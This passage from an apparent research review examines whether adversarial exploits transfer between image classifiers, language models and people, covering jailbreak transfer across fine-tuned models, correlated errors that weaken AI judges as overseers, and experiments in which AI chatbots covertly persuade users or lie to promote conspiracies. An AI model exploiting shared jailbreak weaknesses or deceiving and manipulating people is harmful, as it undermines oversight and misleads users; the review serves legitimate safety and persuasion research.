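Both links matter, and which matters more depends on the kind of image. Some transfer remained even when the source and target networks shared neither. Shuffling the pixels of the perturbations made them almost harmless, so general damage to the images can't explain the transfer. However, the two halves came from the same collection, and the networks had the same task.

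Bortsova and colleagues then repeated the attacks with networks first trained on ImageNet. When source and target had the same design, the score on eye scans fell from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning the target ranked practically every pair in the wrong order. With different designs, it fell to 0.24. Networks with different designs couldn't have started from the same weights, so their extra vulnerability probably came from what both had learned from ImageNet. With tissue samples, training on ImageNet first didn't improve accuracy and made attacks transfer less well.

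Random starting weights seem to have little effect on how often attacks transfer between image classifiers. *TREND* (2020) found that using ten different random starts had no significant effect on how many attacks transferred, although the training algorithm did. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) found that the directions that fool two independently started networks begin to align after the first few training steps, before either network becomes more accurate. Individual attacks are less predictable than the averages. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports that minor changes in how the source model is set up can decide whether a particular adversarial image transfers.

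A model that inherits another model's trained weights can also inherit some of its weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a base model's internal representations help predict which jailbreaks will still work on versions of it with further training. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), images that jailbreak a base model often fail after all of its weights are retrained, though better attacks can still exploit the weaknesses that remain.

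There seems to be no comparable experiment on jailbreaks using models that differ in data, design and starting weights. The small models that Tang and colleagues used were not trained to refuse requests, so they can't be jailbroken. To run such an experiment, someone would have to train many language models from scratch and then give each one safety training, ideally varying that too.

### Mistakes that models from different companies share

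Developers rarely publish enough to trace how commercial models are related, but researchers can compare the models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

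These baselines are probably too low. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people with no common training would also tend to choose them. So part of the agreement may come from the questions.

Common origins account for some of the remaining agreement. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 more points of agreement, and having the same architecture with 7.6. The architecture figure may partly reflect inherited weights, since many public models with the same design are retrained versions of one original. More accurate models also agreed more. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on shared errors was about 13.5 points higher, while coming from the same company added only 2.2.

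One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. Independent models probably wouldn't agree so closely, so the two may have an undisclosed connection, or the leaderboard's records may contain an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

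$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, based on the probability each model gives to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Take two models that are each fully confident in one of four options and right 70% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions by both being right, and on another 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3% by making the same mistake. If they actually agree on 76%, then $\kappa_p$ is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48 = 0.5.

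Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this, and switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, did not seem to be enough to make models more diverse. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Similar methods of training for chat and safety could explain that, but so could distillation, since developers often use other models' outputs at this stage. Comparing only models from different developers doesn't rule out distillation, as Vicuna shows.

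After accounting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

Neither study involved an attacker. Their figures are evidence that the models aren't independent, but only indirect evidence about attacks, because models that make the same ordinary mistakes may still be vulnerable to different exploits.

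### How much evidence do ten related models provide?

The formula for effective sample size, which Hossain and colleagues applied to AI judges, gives a rough answer. Suppose an exploit is tried on ten models, and the correlation between any two models' failures is $\rho = 0.6$. The ten models then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.6} \approx 1.6$$

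independent ones. More models of the same kind hardly help, because the result can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is about 1.7.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each model's result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ results has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big),$$

and the effective sample size is the number of independent results whose average would be equally uncertain. This assumes that every model's result has the same variance, that $\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs, and that every model gets equal weight.

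Weighting every model equally can waste information. Two groups of five identical models, with no correlation between the groups, have an average correlation of 0.44, and the formula correctly counts them as two independent models. Nine identical models and one unrelated model have an average correlation of 0.8, and the formula counts them as only 1.2, because nine of the ten equally weighted results are copies. An analyst who knew the models' lineages could weight each lineage equally and have two independent results.

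The right value of $\rho$ is also uncertain. The leaderboard's 60% agreement can't serve as $\rho$ because it is the share of joint errors that match, not a correlation. Even a correlation measured on exam questions might not hold for attacks. The calculation also applies only to the population the models came from, not to minds that learned in some other way.

### Selecting the attacks that worked

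Selective reporting can make exploits look more widely shared than they are. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 strings, and each has a 10% chance of working on any given model, independently of the others. If they try all the strings on five models, about nine strings will work on at least three models by chance. A paper that presented only those nine would report success rates of 60% or more, but the same strings would work 10% of the time on new models.

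Building an attack string on several models creates a similar problem, because the search keeps changing the string until it works on all of them. A fair test needs models that weren't used to build or choose the string, preferably from different lineages. That can be difficult because the attacker needs the source models' weights, and many public models descend from a few originals.

Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students under many settings, so some were bound to show a strong preference by chance. To allow for this selection, they compared the number of students that beat every control with the number expected from randomly shuffled data. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither initial weights nor data order, 5,010 students beat every control, when chance would rarely have produced more than 586. This is strong evidence that some transfer occurs, but it isn't typical, since about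 four in five students in that condition failed to beat the controls.

Selection can also hide shared weaknesses. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing it, and expected the strings printed in their paper to stop working. If developers blocked only those strings, a later test might find that they no longer transfer, even though the models still share the weakness.

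## Do images that fool machines also fool people?

People are a harder test of the idea that different minds share exploitable weaknesses than any second network is. The human visual system is built differently from an image classifier, and it learns from years of moving, three-dimensional scenes instead of a set of labelled photographs. If an image built to fool networks also misleads people, copied weights or a shared dataset can't be the reason.

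Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so researchers build the images on networks and then show them to people.

### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed targeted perturbations to fool ten convolutional networks at once. Some of the networks had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed each colour value by up to 32 out of 255, which viewers could see, though the animal in the picture generally stayed recognizable. The researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two other networks held back for testing.

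They then showed the images to 38 people for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to cut off visual processing. Depending on the task, people pressed a button to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. For comparison, people also saw the unaltered photographs and photographs with the perturbation turned upside down. An upside-down perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the held-back networks' answers at most 1.5% of the time.

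People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on either kind of control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the gap between adversarial and upside-down perturbations at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial perturbation than with the upside-down one in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once per task.

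A perturbation that lines up with the picture might cover the cat's face, while the upside-down version covers something less useful for recognizing the cat. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures of other things, such as an airplane, with pixel values changed by up to 40 out of 255 to push them towards "cat" or "dog". People still had to answer "cat" or "dog", so both answers were wrong. In all three tasks, they chose the perturbation's target more than half the time. Hiding parts of an airplane wouldn't explain that preference. The bias was reliable in people's faster responses but not in their slowest third.

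Elsayed and colleagues report that the images generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which the networks lacked, may make people more robust. But people may be just as vulnerable to other images that an attack on feedforward networks can't find. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They take this as a sign that covering up useful detail could explain some of the original effect.

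### A small bias that survives unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with much smaller perturbations, limited to between 2 and 16 out of 255. Each trial showed two altered versions of one photograph, which stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Nearly 400 people took part online in each of three experiments, which asked slightly different questions:

- **More or less like itself.** Both pictures showed, say, a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. People chose the more cat-like picture.
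- **Perturbation against mirror image.** One picture was perturbed towards a category it didn't belong to, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- **Two different targets.** One picture of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

Each experiment has a weakness. In the first, a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, the adversarial version looked more distorted than the mirrored one, although a further check suggested that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third avoids both problems, because people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, but the questions were close to nonsense. In all three, people's choices were biased in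 the direction the networks predicted, averaging 3 to 7 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

The bias was detectable even when no colour value changed by more than 2. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the picture that matched the perturbation 52% of the time. A network that hadn't been used to build the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

A simple model shows how different these figures are. Suppose the perturbation decides the answer on a share $s$ of trials, and the viewer picks at random on the rest. The answer then matches the perturbation on

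$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

of trials. For people, 52% gives $s = 4\%$. For the network, 85.3% gives about 71%.

Forced-choice results understate the difference between people and classifiers, because neither answer conflicts with what the picture obviously shows. Someone choosing which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat still knows that both show omelettes. A fooled classifier gives the wrong label even though the correct one is available. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors even with changes of up to 16. A forced choice can therefore reveal sensitivity to a perturbation that would hardly ever change what people say they see.

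Perturbations built on vision transformers worked on people at least as well as those built on convolutional networks, even though convolutional networks borrow parts of their design from the visual cortex. When people had to choose between a picture from each kind of model, they picked the transformers' picture roughly 60% of the time. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures with closer edge-following. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images. If so, at least a few of the patterns that transfer come from the visible world rather than from accidents of one dataset.

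### Can people guess what a machine will see?

Researchers make some adversarial images from scratch, evolving a pattern of lines or coloured static until a network confidently labels it "baseball" or "robin". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people such patterns, along with altered photographs, digits and 3D objects, and usually asked them to guess the network's label. They reported that most people could do this, even for images that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognizable.

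Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how Zhou and Firestone had summarized it. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of *people* who agreed with the machine more often than chance, whereas the reanalysis gives the share of *images* on which the average person agreed with it. All figures in the table are percentages.

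| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Pattern: guess the machine's label out of 48 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static: pick the match out of 8 | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits: pick out of 9 | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
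| 3D objects with an altered surface | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

In the task with 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people would have met this standard without seeing the images. None of the 335 people who took the two versions of this task matched the machine on even half the images.

Average agreement was still above chance, so people were picking up on something in the images. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that they were using crude cues such as colour to rule out labels. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a glowing orange curve a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other options are random, but harder when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten such images, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives,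 but only 28.5% of the time with alternatives that shared the visible cue. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to be confusing, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. But the network had all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from and was still more than 99% confident.

Their experiment most relevant to shared exploits used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on a label over 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were confusing. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with the networks. So an attack can transfer almost perfectly among networks and hardly at all to people. The agreement among networks is less surprising because all ten were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so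 they amount to far fewer than ten independent tests.

People can see some of what the networks respond to, but usually not enough to single out the network's answer. They can also guess a machine's mistake without making it themselves. Zhou and Firestone compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud without believing that the cloud is a dog. They also doubted that people could decipher attacks that make tiny changes to every pixel.

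### Better guides to human vision

All of these images came from attacks on networks that were mostly easy to fool. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, instead used adversarially trained networks to create the perturbations and found a far larger effect on people.

They measured the size of a perturbation by squaring the change to every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with values running from 0 to 1. The limit in their main tests was 30, because random changes up to that size don't disturb people's recognition. Spread over all 150,528 values of the images they used, this corresponds to a typical change per value of

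$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 20$$

out of 255. For comparison, two random ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart on the same scale.

People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations of size 30 from an ordinary ResNet-50 barely affected their answers. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. Random guesses would miss the original 89% of the time, so this result alone could mean that the pictures had become unrecognizable. But when Gaziv and colleagues designed perturbations to make people see a particular animal, people named that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending in a photograph of the intended animal, within the same limit on perturbation size, did not have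 this effect.

Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations disrupted people's answers, so the effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse. The targeted perturbations also worked on ordinary pictures from the internet. People were still harder to disrupt than the networks. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a second adversarially trained network.

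This extends the earlier finding that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better between networks. Adversarial training makes it harder for a network to rely on non-robust features, so an attack on such a network has to alter patterns that are harder to disturb. People evidently use some of these patterns too.

Whether these images count as exploits is less clear. If a perturbation draws a faint dog over a picture of a crab, a person who answers "dog" has arguably noticed something that is now in the picture. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a study of monkey neurons, points out that a limit above about 20 on this scale allows someone to paste in an object from another category without using a model. The blending test doesn't settle this, because blending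 spreads the change over the whole picture while pasting concentrates it in one place. A better control would compare the network's perturbations with small pasted objects or sketches of the same size.

The same problem arises with much smaller images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassified altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled the best networks, even with enough time to look. It concludes that standard tests overstate how far networks lag behind people, because the original label no longer fits what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar informal observation that pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 that fooled one robust model also changed what people saw fairly often. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels square, so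 a small change can more easily make a blurry cat look like a dog.

### Neurons that are easier to fool than the animal

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. They started from an adversarially trained network adjusted to predict the neurons' responses, and followed a cycle:

1. Use the network to find small perturbations that should change each site's response as much as possible.
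2. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the responses.
3. Train the network further on those recordings, and repeat the next day with new images.

After six days, the researchers compared the sites with individual units near the output of image classifiers. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The monkey's sensitivity could be higher than measured, because the researchers attacked the artificial units directly but could only attack the neurons through an imperfect model.

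A perturbation of size 1 on the scale that Gaziv and colleagues used changed an image less than turning a single pixel from black to white, yet the neurons responded measurably. People comparing the original and altered images could tell whether they were identical only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At size 2.5, a perturbation could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred. At size 10, sites fired at an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred natural images.

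Since neurons are this sensitive, it's puzzling that perception seems so stable. Guo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Perception may be less stable than it seems, which human experiments by Gaziv and colleagues later supported for larger perturbations. The brain may also correct errors by combining signals from many neurons. Each attack here targeted only one site, and changing what an animal sees may require coordinated changes to thousands of neurons. The experiment is good evidence that biological neurons can be attacked, but weaker evidence that they share weaknesses with artificial networks, because the researchers spent days fitting the attack to one monkey's brain.

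### Noise that a network takes for a photograph

An adversarial example is a small change to an input that greatly changes a network's response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse, large changes that barely affect a network's response. They adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network, and called the result a model metamer. If the network is insensitive to the same changes as people, people should still recognize in the metamer what the photograph showed.

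People mostly couldn't recognize metamers matched at the last stages of the networks. When they sorted the images into 16 categories, their accuracy was close to chance, while the networks recognized the metamers as easily as the originals. This held for ten vision networks, and people had similar trouble with spoken-word metamers from two speech networks. Changes to training or design made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but in every model, late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognize than natural images.

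These images transferred very poorly to people, but they often failed to transfer between networks too. How well other networks recognized a model's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did, so much of what goes wrong is specific to each network. A gap between people and one network is therefore not necessarily a gap between people and machines in general.

Feather and colleagues also found that models more resistant to adversarial attacks didn't always have more recognizable metamers, so making a network robust doesn't guarantee that it ignores the same things as people.

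### How large a change does it take?

The table puts the main experiments with people on the same scale.

| Perturbations built on | Change per colour value, out of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six networks (Veerabadran and colleagues) | At most 2 | Unlimited | Chose the intended picture 52% of the time (chance 50%) |
| Ten ordinary networks (Elsayed and colleagues) | At most 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control |
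| One ordinary network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Typically 20 | 200 ms | Almost none |
| One adversarially trained network (Gaziv and colleagues) | Typically 20 | 200 ms | Named the intended animal 60% of the time (chance 11%) |

The last two rows differ only in how the researchers trained the source network, so early attempts to fool people failed partly because the attacks were weak. Similarly, targeted attacks between networks seemed hopeless in 2016 but later worked well. People could be more vulnerable than these figures suggest, because a network that matched human vision more closely would presumably produce better attacks.

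So far, the large effects on people have come from changes big enough to add visible traces of another object to the picture. Smaller changes fool networks most of the time but bias people only slightly, an effect that forced-choice tests can detect.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a single image can fool everyone. Veerabadran and colleagues found some images that biased separate groups of participants in the same direction, to varying degrees. Gaziv and colleagues mostly averaged responses from a small number of viewers per image, and they list as an open question which of these weaknesses all people share and which vary between individuals.

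## Do people share weaknesses in judgement and belief?

Researchers can attack a person's choices in the same way as their vision, by building the attack on a model and then trying it on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for three simple games:

1. Record how people play the game under normal conditions.
2. Train a small neural network to predict each person's next move from what has happened so far.
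3. Freeze that network and train a second one, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary scores points when the first network behaves as intended, and it learns by trial and error over a huge number of simulated games.
4. Let the adversary play against new people.

In one game, people chose between two squares and saw a smiling face whenever their choice was rewarded. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward, aiming to make people prefer a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give the target more. It learned to assign the other square's rewards to turns when people were unlikely to choose that square, so they rarely saw them.

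In another game, people had to press a key for a common signal and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the signals. In each of the last game's ten rounds, people received 20 units of money and could pass some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever they passed, and the adversary could return any amount of the tripled sum.

| Game | New participants | Result |
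|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 157 | People chose the intended square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference |
| Key press | 139 | People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Money | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random |

The adversary thus used a model of some people's behaviour to steer other people. This is a kind of transfer from a model to people, and it wouldn't work if everyone learned from rewards in their own way. However, in the first and last games the adversary adapted to each person's earlier moves, so people received different inputs and shared a weakness to a strategy rather than to one fixed input. Only the key-press adversary didn't adapt to people's responses, which makes it the closest of the three to a universal attack. Its effect was small, at about two extra errors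 in 350 trials.

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between different kinds of learner. They trained a separate adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the intended square 73.4% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the adversary designed for people. Against the network that imitated people, the adversary designed for people succeeded 76.4% of the time and the Q-learning adversary 58.1%. Each adversary lost most of its effect on the other kind of learner, even though both kinds learn from rewards and were playing the same game.

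Being easy to steer isn't always a mistake. Someone who chose the same square every time would have collected 25 payments whichever square it was, so preferring the intended one didn't have to cost anything. The money game is a clearer case of exploitation. The adversary gained people's trust by making generous repayments at first, which are normally some evidence that a partner is trustworthy. It then cut repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, also succeeded, so the same method can steer people towards a fair outcome.

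### An illusion that almost everyone may see

People found weaknesses in human judgement long before anyone trained a neural network to look for them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equally long lines ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outward, and the line with the spreading fins looks longer. People who know about the illusion still see one line as longer, but they can correctly say that the lines are equal.

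For decades, psychologists cited this illusion as evidence that people do not all share weaknesses. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. American students saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, seemed hardly to see it. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the illusion's fins as the corners of rooms and houses. If so, the weakness would come from the data a person learned from.

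In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that this is almost certainly wrong. They point out that guppies see the illusion too, and that people feel it in raised lines they trace with a finger, even if they have been blind from birth. They also describe a study of nine children in India whose cataracts had left them blind from early in life. Hours after they first saw clearly, all nine judged the expected line to be longer in every version of the figure. Some of the children may have been able to detect light and movement before surgery, but that would probably have taught them little about the corners of rooms.

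The original data also have problems. The researchers discarded more than half of the participants in some groups, some of them for choosing the illusory answer every time. Including everyone would have moved the Zulu results closer to the Western ones. Most of the groups with weak illusions lived in rectangular houses.

This is a strong case against the idea that carpentry creates the illusion, but the illusion could still vary in strength. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* tested children on four illusion figures, including the Müller-Lyer. The average illusion was 20.1% among German children, 17.7% among Japanese children and 13.9% among children in rural Cameroon. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, which disputes Amir and Firestone's broader conclusion, reports profound differences between people in Namibian villages, a Namibian town, and cities in Britain and the United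 States, including in effects that researchers had assumed to be universal. The illusions it tested may depend on experience in different ways, so both sides could be partly right.

Someone who is very susceptible to one illusion isn't necessarily susceptible to others. *Consistently Inconsistent Perceptual Illusions in Nonhuman Primates* describes a study that tested 490 people on 26 illusions and found large individual differences. It also notes that studies often find only weak correlations between people's susceptibility to different illusions. People therefore seem to have many separate weaknesses rather than one general susceptibility.

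If the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't depend on visual experience, people probably share it because they inherited similar visual systems, much as related models inherit weights. Guppies also see the illusion, which suggests a more general explanation. Amir and Firestone note that the statistics of natural scenes are enough to account for the illusion. Two visual systems might then develop the same bias separately because it usually gives good estimates of length, and both would misjudge the same unusual drawing. But people and fish also have a common ancestor, so we can't tell from guppies whether the bias was inherited or developed separately.

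### Numbers that pull estimates towards them

Anchoring is people's tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number they have just seen. In a large replication project, some people read that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high and others read that it is less than 45,500 feet high, both of which are true. The first group then guessed 11,800 feet on average and the second guessed 34,500.

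That project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 effects from psychology, including anchoring, on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Ten of the effects replicated consistently. Their sizes mostly did not depend on whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they were in the United States. A later analysis led by Olsson-Collentine covered 68 sets of results from 13 such projects, again including anchoring, and found no significant variation between sites in 71% of them. Anchoring clearly isn't limited to one university's students, although these tests can miss real variation, especially when an effect is small.

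Whether anchoring affects every *person* is much harder to establish, because someone who has seen the low number can no longer show what they would have guessed after seeing only the high one. Researchers have tried to get around this by giving each person many questions and calculating an individual score. Röseler and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that such scores are too imprecise to support much of the research comparing susceptible people with resistant ones, though a few other studies have reported reliable measures. The scores could be unreliable because the tests are bad, or because people differ too little in susceptibility for a score to rank them consistently.

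Anchoring, too, is only partly an exploit. Someone who doesn't know how high Everest is might reasonably treat "less than 45,500 feet" as a hint, because people rarely mention limits that are far from the true value. An anchor that people know to be random would be a better test, because it gives no such hint.

A fixed input can also have a drastic effect on a few people and almost none on the rest. In December 1997, flashing red and blue lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* set off seizures in some Japanese viewers, most of them children. Several hundred people went to hospital, out of millions who were watching. Only a small minority of people are sensitive to such flashes, so the episode would probably have seemed harmless in an experiment with a few dozen randomly chosen viewers.

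### Political messages move different groups by similar amounts

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock draws on a series of randomized experiments to argue that political messages generally move people on both sides in the same direction, although many expect them to persuade one side and backfire on the other. Almost everyone moved at least slightly in the direction of the information, and backfire was rare to nonexistent. In experiments with newspaper opinion pieces, for example, Democrats, Republicans and independents moved the same way by similar amounts. The groups still disagreed afterwards because they had started with different views.

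If this holds generally, a persuader may not need to adapt a message to its audience. Argyle (2025) found that a single generic AI-written message changed attitudes about as much as messages customized for the reader or delivered in conversation. Other results are mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization made little difference.

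*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on AI persuasion. Across four studies, 6,923 people in Britain held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, mostly about political questions. The human persuaders had time to prepare and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did in the first study, and AI moved it by about 13.9 points more in the first two studies combined.

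AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policies. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 49 groups defined by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of them. The advantage ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Each AI tailored its replies to the conversation, so people didn't all receive the same text. As with the money game, the experiment therefore shows that one persuader can move many kinds of people, but not that one message can.

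These changes mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the political studies again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### An average can hide who was moved

Suppose a message raises agreement with a policy by an average of 10 points. If $Y_i(1)$ is what person $i$ would answer after reading the message and $Y_i(0)$ is what the same person would answer without it, the effect on that person is

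$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

Each person either reads the message or doesn't, so an experiment can observe only one of these two answers. By assigning people at random and comparing the groups, researchers can estimate the average of $\tau_i$, but many different patterns give the same average:

- Everyone moves by 10 points.
- One person in five moves by 50 points, and nobody else moves.
- Six people in ten move by 30 points, and the other four move 20 points the other way.

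Comparing Democrats with Republicans, or young people with old, doesn't rule out the second and third patterns. If one in five Democrats and one in five Republicans are highly persuadable, both parties will show the same average. Coppock's experiments are good evidence that familiar political groups don't respond in opposite ways, but weaker evidence that almost every individual moves, because an unmeasured difference could separate the people who move from those who don't.

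The spread of answers can also help show whether a message moves everyone equally. If it does, answers should be as spread out among readers as among non-readers. Unequal effects often widen the spread, but they can narrow it if the message mainly moves people who start far from its position. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was likewise larger among people who started further away. It was 8.7 points among those with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high initial agreement, perhaps because the second group had less room to move.

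Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of them might have changed their answers anyway, and about half still didn't support the policy after talking to AI, the most effective persuader in the experiment. A jailbreak that worked on half of all models would be considered highly transferable but far from universal.

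### When is persuasion an exploit?

Changing someone's mind isn't in itself an attack. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

Some research suggests AI persuades mainly by giving reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that tried to talk them out of it. The AI was much less effective when it had to argue without evidence. When it only supplied facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard version. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, though the experiment couldn't rule out a modest loss. If the AI had been using an exploit that relied on people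 not noticing it, the warning should have made it less effective.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared open and hidden persuasion directly. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things:

- A chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, for eight weeks.
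- An ordinary chatbot.
- An ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The difference may come mostly from how much argument people read, because the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, while the open conversation was about nothing else. So the gap doesn't necessarily mean that people are better protected against hidden influence than against open argument. Whatever the explanation, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations.

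But even open, fact-filled argument can mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI argued against the theory with some people and for it with others, and it was allowed to lie. It substantially changed average belief in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people rated it as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind, later corrections reversed the damage, and telling the AI to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

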